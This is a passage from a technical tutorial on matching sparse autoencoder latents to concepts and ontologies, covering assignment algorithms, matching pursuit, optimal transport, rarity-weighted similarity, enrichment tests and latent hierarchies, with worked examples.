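| Yellow throat | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Striped belly | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The best-latent rule assigns P to both yellow concepts. The mutual-best rule assigns P only to "yellow head" and leaves "yellow throat" without a match. The best one-to-one assignment matches Q to "yellow head", P to "yellow throat" and R to "striped belly", for a total of 2.0. Keeping P for "yellow head" would reduce the total to 1.6. A one-to-one assignment can therefore separate a concept and a latent that are each other's best match.

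The usual way to find this assignment is the *Hungarian algorithm*. First turn each score into a cost by subtracting it from 1:

| Concept | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow head | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Yellow throat | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Striped belly | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Subtract the smallest cost in each row from the whole row, then do the same for each column:

| Concept | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
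| Yellow head | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Yellow throat | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Striped belly | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

Every complete assignment uses each row and column once, so these subtractions lower all the totals equally and don't change which assignment has the lowest total. An assignment that uses only zeros must be the best, and here the only one is Q, P and R. If no complete assignment uses only zeros, the algorithm keeps adjusting rows and columns until one does.

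With fifty dissimilar concepts and 16,000 latents, few concepts have the same best latent, so the one-to-one and best-latent rules will usually give the same matches. The results differ more when the two lists being matched have similar lengths. Suvorikova and colleagues matched latents between autoencoders with 64 latents each. On stories about families, the average activation similarity was 0.57 under a one-to-one assignment and 0.62 when several latents could match the same one.

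None of these rules handles splitting well. Suppose "dog" is split across four latents that cover 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of dog pictures, with no false positives. Their F1 scores are 0.571, 0.462, 0.333 and 0.182. The best-latent rule picks the first and misses 60% of the dog pictures. It may do worse if there is also a latent for animals that is active on every dog picture and on an equal number of other pictures. That latent has an F1 of 0.667, so the rule picks it over all four dog latents. Ranking by F0.5 instead puts the best dog latent (0.769) above the animal latent (0.556).

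### A small group for each concept

Klotz and colleagues propose *Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit*, which builds a group of latents for each concept. It represents labels and activations as ones and zeros, and keeps a *residual*, the labelled examples that the group hasn't yet covered. The steps are:

1. Set the residual to the concept's labels, and start with an empty group.
2. Score every latent against the residual with Fβ, and pick the highest.
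3. Remove from the residual every input on which that latent is active.
4. Combine the latent with the group by logical OR, so that the group counts as active wherever at least one of its latents is active.
5. Compute the group's F1 against the original labels. If it hasn't risen, drop the new latent and stop. Otherwise keep the latent and return to step 2, until the group reaches a chosen maximum size.

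Suppose there are ten images, and the concept appears in images 1 to 4.

| Latent | Active on images | F1 against images 1 to 4 | F1 against the residual after picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 0.667 | 0 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 0.571 | 0.8 |
| C | 1 to 10 | 0.571 | 0.333 |

With β = 1, the algorithm picks A first, which leaves images 3 and 4 in the residual. It then picks B, which now has the highest score. Together, A and B are active on images 1 to 5, so precision is 0.8, recall is 1 and F1 rises from 0.667 to 0.889. The residual is now empty, so no other latent can raise F1. Adding C would make the group active on all ten images and lower F1 to 0.571, so the algorithm stops with A and B.

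Taking the two latents with the highest individual scores is less reliable because B, which completes the group, ties for second place with C, which ruins it.

#### How much the groups help

Klotz and colleagues tested the method on CUB, a set of bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes, and on COCO's 80 object categories. They trained four types of autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on embeddings from CLIP and from DINOv2, another image model. Groups of up to three latents consistently scored higher than the best single latent across all four autoencoder types and both datasets.

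With β = 1, adding latents could not have lowered the raw F1, because the algorithm starts with the same first latent and keeps another only if F1 rises. The advantage is still informative because it remained after the researchers subtracted the score that an untrained autoencoder achieved under the same rule. On CUB, however, the groups scored well below linear classifiers trained directly on the CLIP embeddings, so the latents had recovered only part of the available information.

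The groups also did much better than lists of the individually best latents. In one autoencoder with 2,048 latents trained on COCO embeddings, the ten individually best latents together scored 0.16 above the untrained baseline, compared with 0.40 for matching pursuit with a limit of ten. Part of this gap comes from the stopping rule, since matching pursuit can use fewer than ten latents, while the list always contains ten.

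Scores levelled off at about three latents, so Klotz and colleagues recommend a maximum of three, with β = 0.5. When they raised the limit to 20, half of the bird attributes used five latents or fewer, and very few used more than ten.

The dog example shows why a β below 1 helps. With β = 1, the algorithm starts with the animal latent, which covers every dog. The residual is then empty, and F1 stays at 0.667 because OR can add activity but never remove it. With β = 0.5, the algorithm starts with the latent that covers 40% of dogs and adds the next two. These three cover 90% of dogs without false positives, for an F1 of 0.947.

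#### Discarding activation strength

Klotz and colleagues deliberately treat activations as ones and zeros, discarding their strength. They regard a latent as insufficiently disentangled if it represents one concept when weakly active and another when strongly active. A method that used strength might give such a latent a higher score for matching one of the two concepts.

A similar method that uses the raw activations was competitive with the binary method on COCO in small and medium autoencoders, but fell behind in the largest. On CUB, the raw-activation method scored barely above an untrained autoencoder. The binary method also did better in a test that changed one attribute of an image at a time. However, the matching score ignores activation strength, so it probably favours the binary method, which also ignores it.

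Ignoring how strongly a latent activates makes sense for judging whether an autoencoder has separated its concepts, but it can mean missing a good match when the goal is only to detect a concept. For example, if latent C had an activation of 5 on images 1 to 4 and 1 on the rest, a threshold of 2 would make it a perfect detector on its own. The algorithm works equally well with activations cut off at a higher threshold.

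#### What OR can't do

Joining latents by OR works for splitting, where each latent covers some of the concept's cases. It also works for absorption, since a Border Collie latent covers cases that the "dog" latent misses. It doesn't work when a concept is the overlap of two broader ones.

Klotz and colleagues motivate their method with "striped belly", which might be represented by one latent for stripes and another for bellies. Suppose that 20 of 100 birds have striped bellies, 40 have stripes somewhere, and 80 have a visible belly. The stripes latent alone has an F1 of 0.667. Adding the belly latent makes the group active on at least 80 birds, and F1 falls to 0.4 or less. Requiring both latents to be active would help, but the group would still include birds with striped wings and plain bellies. Similarly, three of the four images that most activated the group for "orange upperparts" showed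 birds that were orange underneath instead.

(The paper's formula for the final score contains a logical AND, which conflicts with its algorithm. OR is the version to implement.)

Scoring latents against the residual has a smaller flaw. Suppose a latent D is active on images 2, 3 and 4. Once A has been chosen, D ties with B, because image 2 is no longer in the residual and counts as a false positive for D. But A and D together match the concept perfectly, and A and B don't. Scoring each candidate by the F1 of the group with that candidate added would choose D, with little extra computation.

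### Dividing a latent among several counterparts

Grouping latents shows which ones belong to a concept, but not how much each contributes. Fractional assignment specifies these contributions, and researchers have mostly used it to match units with units. It solves the same kind of transport problem that Cao and colleagues solved, which is to move weight at the lowest total cost. Here, though, the weight, or "mass", belongs to the units themselves. The resulting table of amounts moved is called a *transport plan*.

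*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) gives equal mass to all units on the same side, so the result is a one-to-one assignment when both sides have the same number of units. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) uses the same method, then averages the correlation between each unit on one side and the mixture that the transport plan assigns to it.

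Giving all latents in an autoencoder equal mass forces mismatches when only some latents split. Suppose one autoencoder has latents for dogs and cats, and another has latents for small dogs, large dogs and cats. Each latent in the first has a mass of 1/2, and each in the second can receive 1/3. The first cat latent can send only 1/3 to the second cat latent, so the remaining 1/6 has to go to the dog latents.

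Suvorikova and colleagues avoid this by weighting each latent by its share of the autoencoder's total *energy*. A latent's energy is its mean squared activation when atoms have length 1. If dogs account for 60% of the energy in both autoencoders, divided equally between small and large dogs, the plan moves 0.3 to each dog latent and 0.4 from one autoencoder's cat latent to the other's.

Write aⱼ and bₖ for the energy shares of latents j and k, and Pⱼₖ for the mass that moves between them. The plan minimises

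Σ Pⱼₖ cⱼₖ + ε × (spreading term)

where the cost cⱼₖ is 2 minus twice the activation similarity. The amounts leaving latent j must add up to aⱼ, and those arriving at latent k must add up to bₖ. The spreading term is smallest when every latent divides its mass in proportion to the sizes of all its possible counterparts, so a larger ε gives a more diffuse plan.

Each entry in the plan gives two fractions, Pⱼₖ/aⱼ and Pⱼₖ/bₖ, which can be very different. In a tiny language model trained on children's stories, latent 21 of one autoencoder and latent 13 of another were both most active on words such as "mom" and "dad". On stories about families, 98.75% of latent 21's mass went to latent 13, but this made up only 54.76% of latent 13's mass, with the rest coming from other latents. Latent 21 therefore has about 55% as much energy as latent 13. A single similarity score would have hidden this asymmetry.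 A high fraction doesn't prove that two latents mean the same thing, since it depends on the transport cost, the data and ε.

In a simple model of splitting, the fraction of a latent's mass that goes to each narrower latent equals the share of energy that the narrower latent takes over. In a similar model of absorption, with ε close to zero, the fraction equals the share of energy absorbed. If Border Collies account for a tenth of a "dog" latent's energy, a tenth of its mass goes to the Border Collie latent that absorbed them. These results hold for the affected latents in isolation, but in a full autoencoder other latents can also receive some of this mass.

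Raising ε spreads each latent across many more counterparts. In the tiny model, which had 64 latents per autoencoder, the average latent was effectively divided among 2.7 counterparts at ε = 0.03, 5.7 at 0.10 and 24 at 0.30. Matching an autoencoder with itself is a useful check, because each latent's mass should stay on that latent. At ε = 0.10, 99.8% of the mass did so in the tiny model, but only 77–81% in GPT-2 and 28–29% in Pythia-160M. The 98.75% figure comes from the tiny model at ε = 0.10, so the spreading term probably distorts it little. In Pythia-160M, a matching at the same ε would be a poor guide to individual latents.

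Small samples can also cause errors. Resampling whole documents gives a confidence interval for each fraction, but the interval is reliable only if the sample includes the documents that strongly affect the result. In one simulation, 0.5% of documents had a large effect. Of 200 samples of 64 documents each, 145 contained none of these documents, and all 145 gave wrong intervals.

Using optimal transport to match latents to named concepts requires choosing a mass for each concept, because a concept has no energy of its own. Its share of the labelled examples could serve as the mass, but this choice is somewhat arbitrary. For most concept lists, assigning a small group of latents to each concept is simpler. Transport is more useful for transferring names from one autoencoder to another.

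For the four dog latents, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | What "dog" receives |
|---|---|
| Best latent | The latent covering 40% of dogs, or the animal latent if F1 decides |
| Mutual best | The same latent, or nothing if that latent fits another concept better |
| One-to-one | One latent, while the others remain free for other concepts |
| Small group, β = 0.5 | Three latents covering 90% of dogs, or all four if the limit allows |
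| Fractional | All four, with shares of about 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% if their activations are equally strong |

### Leaving a concept or a latent unmatched

Some concepts have no good latent, so a rule that always returns one will give them a bad match. "Purple underparts" is rare in CUB, and none of the four images that most activated its matched group showed the attribute. Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit doesn't prevent this, because the group's F1 starts at zero and any latent that overlaps with the concept raises it.

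The simplest remedy is to require a minimum F1, measured on examples not used to choose the latents. The right minimum depends on the F1 that chance would produce, which a later section covers. Klotz and colleagues suggest that if a concept needs more than ten latents, the autoencoder probably hasn't learned it properly. But a low F1 may also come from bad labels. Some birds that activated the group for "striped breast" had visible stripes but no label for them, so it is worth checking the false positives before giving up on a concept.

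The mutual-best rule automatically leaves some concepts unmatched, but it considers only how scores rank, not how high they are. A latent and a concept can be each other's best match with an F1 of 0.05, so the rule still needs a minimum score.

The Hungarian algorithm can leave a concept unmatched by assigning it to a dummy latent. This requires one dummy per concept, each scored at the minimum for a match. Dummies favour fewer, stronger matches, so the result can differ from removing weak pairs afterwards. With a minimum of 0.65 in the earlier table, removing weak pairs leaves Q matched to "yellow head" and P to "yellow throat", both at 0.7. With dummies, matching P to "yellow head" and leaving the other two concepts unmatched gives the best total, 2.1 including the dummies' scores.

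Fractional assignment has an equivalent in *partial* transport, which can leave some mass unmoved. *Learning Partial Graph Matching via Optimal Partial Transport* (2024) determines how much mass to move as part of the optimisation, rather than fixing it in advance. If each unit of unmatched mass incurs a penalty of λ on each side, moving a unit is worthwhile only when its transport cost is below 2λ, so pairs above that limit receive no mass. Suvorikova and colleagues also consider a version with softer penalties. Because its spreading term gives every pair at least a little mass, that version can show that a latent is poorly matched but not that it is completely unmatched.

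When the concept list is short, most latents will have no match, which is not evidence that they are meaningless. Klotz and colleagues suggest that some represent low-level or background properties that nobody labelled. Assigning unmatched latents to the nearest concept would only lower the precision of concepts that already have good matches.

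## Matching to an ontology and finding the right level in it

The rules in the last section work on any list of concepts, but an ontology's terms come with definitions, parents and often examples. We can run a language model on these and compare terms by the latents they activate, without labelled data. The terms are also nested, which makes naming harder. A latent that is active on corgis is also active on dogs and on animals, so all three names are true of it, but they aren't equally good.

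### Weighting latents by rarity

In the "trainstation" example from the first section, Yang and colleagues matched a class in one knowledge base to a class in another with a method they call SAE-IDF. IDF stands for inverse document frequency, a weight from text search that makes rare words count for more than common ones. The method has four steps:

1. Put the term into short texts built from its own ontology, such as its definition, its parents and its "part of" relations. The term comes last, so the model has already read the context.
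2. Run each text through the model and the encoder, and keep the activations on the term's own tokens. Average them over the tokens and then over the texts. The result is the term's *sparse code*, with one number per latent.
3. Multiply each number by its latent's weight, max(0, log(N / (1 + df))). N is the number of terms in a reference collection, and df is the number of those terms on which the latent is active.
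4. Rank the candidates by the cosine similarity between their weighted codes and the query's.

Suppose the collection has 1,000 terms, and three latents are active on 999, 9 and 9 of them. The first latent's weight is log(1000/1000) = 0, and the other two each have a weight of log(1000/10) = 4.6. The query's code is (10, 1, 0), the right answer's is (2, 1, 0), and a wrong answer's is (10, 0, 1). Without weighting, the wrong answer has the higher cosine with the query, 0.990 against 0.934, because both have a large activation on the first latent, which is active on nearly every term. Weighting changes the three codes to (0, 4.6, 0), (0, 4.6, 0) and (0, 0, 4.6), so the right answer's cosine rises to 1 and the wrong answer's falls to 0.

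The weight multiplies both codes, so a latent's contribution to their inner product grows with the square of its weight. A latent active on 99 of the terms has half the weight of one active on 9, so it contributes a quarter as much for the same activations.

Something similar happens in practice. In Gemma-2-9B, one latent described as "mathematical or programming notation" is active on 99% of the tokens in a large sample of text. It was among the five largest contributors to 99% of the correct matches that Yang and colleagues examined when the codes were unweighted, and to none of them when the codes were weighted. When they matched the Chinese term for "fee" to English terms, the right answer, "fee for conference", ranked 13th by the model's raw activation vectors and 40th by unweighted codes. Weighting moved it to first, with 88% of the cosine similarity coming from a latent for "fees and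 payment structures".

*Latent Terms* (2026) makes a similar claim about text-retrieval models. It treats their latents as a vocabulary for BM25, a standard search formula that also gives rare words more weight.

#### Results on ontologies

Two of the tests used biomedical ontologies. One matched diseases in the US National Cancer Institute's thesaurus to the Disease Ontology, with 100 candidates per query. The other matched mouse anatomy to human anatomy, with all 3,298 human terms as candidates. Three other tests matched Chinese, Russian and Arabic terms about academic conferences to English terms from a different ontology.

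The scores below are *mean reciprocal ranks* for Gemma-2-9B. A query scores 1 if the right answer comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and the table gives the average. "Main direction removed" means subtracting the average vector and then removing the direction with the most variance.

| Method | Diseases | Anatomy | Chinese | Russian | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | 0.779 | 0.734 | 0.230 | 0.234 | 0.238 |
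| Raw activation vectors | 0.701 | 0.812 | 0.650 | 0.644 | 0.595 |
| Raw vectors, main direction removed | 0.732 | 0.864 | 0.760 | 0.751 | 0.702 |
| Raw vectors, whitened | not reported | not reported | 0.136 | 0.156 | 0.170 |
| Random dictionary, weighted | 0.692 | 0.788 | 0.533 | 0.542 | 0.425 |
| Latents, unweighted | 0.696 | 0.801 | 0.404 | 0.252 | 0.225 |
| SAE-IDF | 0.817 | 0.886 | 0.754 | 0.765 | 0.722 |

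SAE-IDF beat the raw vectors on all five tasks, and resampling the queries suggests that none of these gains is due to chance. On diseases, plain text matching is a stronger baseline than the raw vectors because about half of the correct biomedical pairs have identical labels, and SAE-IDF beats it by only about 0.04.

Latents outperform raw vectors at cross-lingual matching, but removing one direction from the raw vectors works about as well as using latents, and the differences are within noise in all three languages. In these tasks, the main advantage of latents is that a person can read why two terms matched.

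The ablations show that the method needs both the learned latents and the weighting. Unweighted learned latents did worse than raw vectors on all five tasks, and so did a weighted random dictionary with the same size and average sparsity as the learned one. The weighted random dictionary beat the unweighted learned latents on all three cross-lingual tasks, so a good dictionary is of little use here if a few very common latents dominate the cosine.

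Whitening did very badly at matching terms across languages, although it beat SAE-IDF on two knowledge-graph tasks by margins within noise. Removing the 36 directions with the most variance also lowered the cross-lingual scores, to about 0.25. The meaning that terms share across languages may therefore lie mostly in high-variance directions, which whitening shrinks.

#### Where the method fails or ties

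With Llama-3.1-8B in place of Gemma, SAE-IDF only tied with text matching on diseases (0.779 for both). On anatomy it scored 0.844, below the 0.871 for raw vectors with the main direction removed. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model trained for retrieval, scored higher than the Gemma version of SAE-IDF on anatomy, Chinese and Russian, but clearly lower on diseases (0.739) and slightly lower on Arabic.

The method also depends on what the model can interpret. No method scored above 0.03 at matching different notations for the same molecule. Scores for most methods rose when language models added context by writing a description of each conference term. With these descriptions, raw vectors with the main direction removed matched or beat SAE-IDF in all three languages.

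The choice of reference collection also matters. Weights based on how often latents are active in general text did worse than weights based on the ontologies, scoring 0.710 against 0.754 for Chinese. This makes sense because a latent for "disease" is probably rare in general text but active on almost every term in a disease ontology, so it can't help tell those terms apart.

These tests don't show whether the method can recognise when a term has no counterpart, because every query had a correct answer among the candidates. Yang and colleagues tested whether the gap between the two highest cosine similarities indicates a reliable match. The gap helped a lot on some tasks, but on the cross-lingual ones SAE-IDF could answer only 34–44% of queries if 90% of its answers had to be correct.

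SAE-IDF matches terms to terms, but it can also suggest names for latents. On ontology and knowledge-graph terms, one or two latents typically supply at least half of the cosine similarity. If two ontologies list the same concept and one latent supplies most of the similarity, that latent is a good candidate for the concept, found without labels. It still needs checking on labelled examples. In one case, the Chinese term for "has first name" was wrongly matched to "has name" because both activated a latent described as "variable names in programming code".

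### Averaging over languages

Rarity weighting reduces the influence of latents that are active on everything. Latents that respond to the wording of a text also add noise. In *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025) tried to remove these by describing each ontology class in two languages and keeping only the latents active in both.

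They used 16 ontologies about academic conferences, with 867 classes and 174 known matches. A program turned each class and its relations into English text, either a short summary or a longer description, and an online service translated it into French and Chinese. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 2B and autoencoders at each of its 26 layers. They kept only the latents that were active on both the English text and the translation, and averaged the two activations of each. They then compared classes by the cosine between the averaged codes.

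To score the result, they gave each pair of classes a 1 if it was a known match and a 0 if not, and computed the correlation between this label and the cosine (a *point-biserial correlation*, which is Pearson correlation with a yes-or-no variable). Only 174 of about 95,000 pairs were matches, so they used a random sample of the others of equal size. These are the averages:

| Text | English only | English and French | English and Chinese |
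|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Longer description | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Averaging raised the correlation in all four comparisons, though barely for French with the longer description. But most randomly chosen pairs are easy to reject, so a correlation of 0.39 doesn't mean the right match usually ranks first. The experiment also had no control that averaged two English wordings of the same class, so some of the gain could come from having two texts instead of one.

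The latents that remain aren't obviously about the concept, either. For the class "Author", averaging English and Chinese left three latents, whose automatic descriptions concern the token "Sant", numerical outputs and the token "N". This example seems to come from the model's first layer, where latents often respond to individual tokens, so later layers may look better. But keeping only latents shared across languages can't remove one that is active on every text in every language, so it would be worth combining the method with rarity weighting, which targets those latents.

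### Choosing the level

With labelled examples, F1 can choose between a broad term and a narrow one, as long as everything labelled "corgi" also counts as "dog".

Suppose the data include 1,000 dogs, of which 100 are corgis, and a latent is active on 80 dogs, 78 of them corgis.

| Term | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corgi | 78/80 = 0.975 | 78/100 = 0.78 | 0.867 |
| Dog | 80/80 = 1 | 80/1,000 = 0.08 | 0.148 |

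Choosing by F1 clearly gives "corgi", while choosing by precision alone would give "dog". A broader term never has lower precision than a narrower term beneath it, because moving up an "is a" hierarchy can turn false positives into correct cases but not the reverse. Checking only whether a generated description fits the top examples is also a test of precision, so "animal" will always pass if "corgi" does.

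The answer also depends on the mix of examples in the data. If the same latent were tested on 100 corgis and only ten other dogs, with the same 80 activations, its F1 for "dog" would be 0.842, nearly as high as for "corgi". So the data need to include plenty of dogs that aren't corgis, just as a test for "smile" needs unsmiling portraits.

#### Absorption at the chosen level

Like activation similarity, F1 can be high despite absorption. Suppose 100 of 1,000 dogs are corgis, and a dog latent is inactive on the corgis but active on the other 900 dogs and nothing else. It has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.9 for "dog", so its F1 is 0.947, which most people would accept as a match.

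The remedy is to use the ontology's links to compute recall separately for each child of the term. This latent has a recall of 0 on corgis and 1 on every other breed, the pattern that absorption produces. A latent that missed the same number of dogs at random would have a recall of about 0.9 on every breed. The two latents have the same F1, but only the first is likely to have a partner latent that covers the missing cases.

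If that partner is the corgi latent from the previous example, combining the two with OR covers 978 of the 1,000 dogs and raises F1 to 0.989. The increase looks small because corgis are a tenth of the dogs, but recall on corgis rises from 0 to 0.78.

### Grading a near miss

So far we have treated a name as either right or wrong, but some wrong names are much closer than others. "Dog" is a better name for a corgi latent than "teapot". An ontology lets us grade a wrong name by its distance from the right one.

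The simplest measure is *path length*, the number of links between two terms. Another uses their *nearest common ancestor*, the most specific term that covers both. *Semantic Depth Matters* (2025), which uses these distances to explain the mistakes of image classifiers, defines the *shared depth* of two terms as the depth of this ancestor in the hierarchy. *Wu–Palmer similarity* also takes the depths of the two terms into account:

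2 × depth(nearest common ancestor) / (depth(first term) + depth(second term))

For example, put "thing" at depth 1, "animal" and "artefact" at depth 2, "dog", "cat" and "teapot" at depth 3, and "corgi", "poodle" and "Siamese" at depth 4. If the right name is "corgi", the wrong names score as follows:

| Name given | Path length | Nearest common ancestor | Wu–Palmer similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | Dog | 0.86 |
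| Poodle | 2 | Dog | 0.75 |
| Animal | 2 | Animal | 0.67 |
| Siamese | 4 | Animal | 0.50 |
| Teapot | 5 | Thing | 0.29 |

Both measures rank "dog" first and "teapot" last, but neither ranks "poodle" and "animal" well. Every corgi is an animal and none is a poodle, yet path length scores the two names equally and Wu–Palmer scores "poodle" higher. It therefore makes sense to report, along with the distance, whether the wrong name is an ancestor, a descendant or neither. In monitoring, naming a latent after an ancestor overstates what it will detect, and naming it after a descendant understates it.

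Path length also counts every link as the same distance. In real ontologies, one branch may have ten levels where another has three, only because its editors cared more about it. Wu–Palmer similarity reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because it uses depth, which is also a count of links. When terms have several parents, as in the Gene Ontology, researchers usually use the shortest path or the deepest common ancestor. Researchers also need to decide beforehand whether "part of" links count. If they do, a mitochondrion and its envelope are one link apart, even though neither is a kind of the other.

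#### Placing a latent by the spread of its examples

The same distances can be used to place a latent at a level of the ontology without naming it first. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes every ImageNet class on which a latent is active and finds the smallest branch of WordNet that contains them all. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled images, and the version used here has 1,000 classes taken from WordNet. A second measure, *ontological coverage*, shows how fully the latent covers that branch.

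One stray class can distort both measures. Suppose an ontology has 1,000 classes, including 100 dog breeds, and a latent is active on 90 of the breeds. The smallest branch containing all of them is "dog", and coverage is 0.9. If the latent is also active on teapots, the smallest branch might be "thing", which contains all 1,000 classes, and coverage would fall to 0.091. The paper acknowledges this problem and also acknowledges that a latent active on a single class always has a coverage of 1.

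Averaging over pairs is less fragile. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) takes the 16 images that most activate a latent, finds the nearest common ancestor of each pair in a taxonomy of species, and averages the depths of those ancestors. One stray image affects only 15 of the 120 pairs. An average of 2 means the images typically come from different classes within one phylum.

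The paper applied this to an autoencoder that learns nested groups of latents, from a few general ones to many specific ones. The average depths for the five groups were 3.33, 2.92, 3.85, 3.86 and 4.06, so later groups were mostly more specific, though the second was less specific than the first. Because the measure uses only the strongest activations, a dog latent that is strongest on corgis would look like a corgi latent. The top images can suggest a level, but the choice should depend on recall for the broader term, which in this example is the share of all dog images that activate the latent.

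### Enrichment tests

Biologists have long used tests to assign ontology terms to sets of genes, and they now apply the same tests to latents. An *enrichment test* checks whether a given Gene Ontology term is more common among the genes on which a latent is active than expected by chance.

Let N be the number of genes in the data, K the number annotated with the term, n the number on which the latent is active, and k the number with both. If the latent had nothing to do with the term, the chance of an overlap of at least k would be

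Σᵢ₌ₖ C(K, i) × C(N − K, n − i) / C(N, n)

where the sum runs up to the largest possible overlap, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the one-sided form of *Fisher's exact test*. For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 genes have the term "mitotic cell cycle", and a latent is active on 50 genes, of which ten have the term. Chance would produce an overlap of 0.5 on average, and the probability of ten or more is below one in ten billion.

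But this is a bad match, with a precision of 0.2, a recall of 0.1 and an F1 of only 0.133. The test shows only that the latent and the term are related, not that the latent stands for the term. We can use the test to make a shortlist from thousands of terms, then use F1 to choose from that list.

Testing thousands of latents against thousands of terms also produces many small probabilities by chance. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure limits the expected share of false findings to a chosen level q. It sorts the m probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most q times its rank divided by m, and accepts that one and all those before it. With q = 0.05 and probabilities of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.2 and 0.6, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so it accepts the first three.

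Nested terms cause a further problem. Every gene for the mitotic cell cycle is also a gene for the cell cycle, so both terms tend to pass. One way to choose between them is to test the broader term again without the narrower term's genes. Suppose 300 genes have the term "cell cycle", and the latent is active on 12 of them, including the ten mitotic ones. Removing the 100 mitotic genes leaves an overlap of two, where chance would produce about 0.8. That is weak evidence for the broader term, so "mitotic cell cycle" is the better label.

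#### What the tests find

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applied Fisher's test and the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to latents from two models trained on gene activity in single cells. In one layer of one model, scGPT, 2,028 of 2,048 latents (99.0%) were enriched for at least one of 56 cell types. The types grouped in biologically sensible ways, with some latents enriched for immune cells and others for kidney or lung cells. But because almost every latent passed, the test does little to distinguish latents that represent a cell type from latents that are merely more active in some tissues.

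Studies that require more than enrichment may label far fewer latents. *RumiFold* (2026) trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on a protein-folding model and compared the latents with 562 concepts for single positions in a protein and 8,714 for whole proteins, including Gene Ontology terms. It labeled 13.7% of the latents, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. The two studies used different models and rules, so the gap between 99.0% and 13.7% doesn't measure either model's quality.

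*RumiFold* also made the comparison before and after training the folding model to predict Gene Ontology terms. The share of labelled latents hardly changed from 13.6%, but the number of active-site concepts with their own latent rose from 13 to 19, out of 69. Most of the labelled latents detected a protein family or domain and were active on only a few positions in each protein. Such a latent can still identify which proteins have a term.

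### Do latents form hierarchies of their own?

If an autoencoder's latents formed a hierarchy like the ontology's, we could match whole branches instead of single terms. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested for such a hierarchy in six types of autoencoder, one standard and five whose design encourages some structure. They trained the autoencoders on representations from CLIP, DINOv2 and the language model Gemma 4, using captioned images from the web.

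Most autoencoders don't output a hierarchy, so the researchers built one from the activations. They linked a broader latent to a narrower one if at least 90% of the narrower latent's total activation fell on images where the broader one was also active. They then removed small fragments, latents with too many children, and redundant links, such as one from "animal" to "corgi" when the two were already connected through "dog".

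They scored the result in several ways. For a "dog" latent with breed latents below it, the main checks are:

| Check | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Abstractness | Whether the images that activate "corgi" are more alike than those that activate "dog" |
| Sibling similarity | How similar the top images of the different breed latents are |
| Implication | How often "dog" is active when "corgi" is |
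| Dominance | When both are active, how often "dog" is at least as strong as "corgi" |
| Refinement | When "dog" is active, how often at least one breed latent is too |
| Correlation | When at least one breed latent is active, whether "dog" is stronger when the strongest breed latent is |

None of these uses human labels, but Grandien and colleagues tested the first two on ImageNet's hierarchy, treating class membership as activation. Abstractness held for 94% of the links, so it seems a reasonable stand-in for the human ordering. The same test couldn't evaluate implication, because every corgi image is a dog image by definition.

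#### Shallow hierarchies

The standard autoencoder did better than one might expect. On CLIP, about a third of its 6,144 latents fit into the hierarchy, with good scores for abstractness and sibling similarity, but nearly all of these were in the top two levels. WordNet has far more levels, so most of its intermediate terms would have no obvious place in such a hierarchy.

Only the type that produced the "smile" latent, used in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, went much deeper. It placed 3,341 latents, 1,147 of them at the third level or below. Even with this type, the clear difference in specificity was between the first and second levels. From the second level down, the average Jaccard overlap between a latent's activity and its closest sibling's was nearly 0.5, so some of the added depth may come from near-duplicates.

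Building the hierarchy into the autoencoder didn't solve the problem, because fixed links between latents don't guarantee that their meanings are related. One type had a fixed tree of 361 parents with 16 children each. The links guaranteed that parents and children were active together, but the images that activated the children had little in common and were usually more varied than those for the parent.

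#### Soft absorption

The most useful finding for matching is *soft absorption*, a milder kind of absorption in which the "dog" and "corgi" latents are both active, but the "dog" latent weakens as the "corgi" latent strengthens. The average correlation between parent and child activations was positive for every type of autoencoder on which the researchers could measure it, but each type had a substantial number of parents with negative correlations.

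Suppose a dog latent has an activation of 8 on most dogs, 6 on partly hidden corgis and 3 on clearly visible ones. With a threshold of zero, its recall on corgis is 1, so the check by breed shows no problem. With a threshold of 5, it misses the clearly visible corgis but still detects the partly hidden ones. The check should therefore use the threshold that will apply in practice. It also helps to see whether the missed cases are the ones where a narrower latent is strongest.

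Ordinary absorption is harder to see in this study because the method for building the hierarchy mostly excludes it. If the dog latent doesn't activate on corgis, the hierarchy doesn't link the two. Implication scores are high partly for the same reason. Replacing the linking rule with a similarity measure that doesn't require such consistent activation left the main comparisons between autoencoders unchanged, but lowered the scores for implication, dominance and correlation.

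The links in a learned hierarchy aren't always "is a" links. One branch grouped birds but also included angels, presumably because of their wings. Under "chicken" it had roosters and hens, but also eggs, which aren't a kind of chicken. Another branch put swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under "pool", probably because CLIP was trained on captions, where the same word covers all three. An ontology would keep these apart. For matching, a learned hierarchy is therefore best used to find candidates, such as narrower latents that might cover a broad latent's missing cases. The ontology's links and labelled examples should then be used to decide which candidates belong.

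## Checking that a match is real

A high score is weak evidence for a match, because the best of thousands of latents will score well on almost any concept. Five tests can catch the most common errors. The first two take little work, and if a match fails either, there is no need to run the others.

| Test | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Chance | Random directions or shuffled labels score about as well, or the score collapses on new data |
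| Untrained autoencoder | An autoencoder with random weights has a latent that fits the concept about as well |
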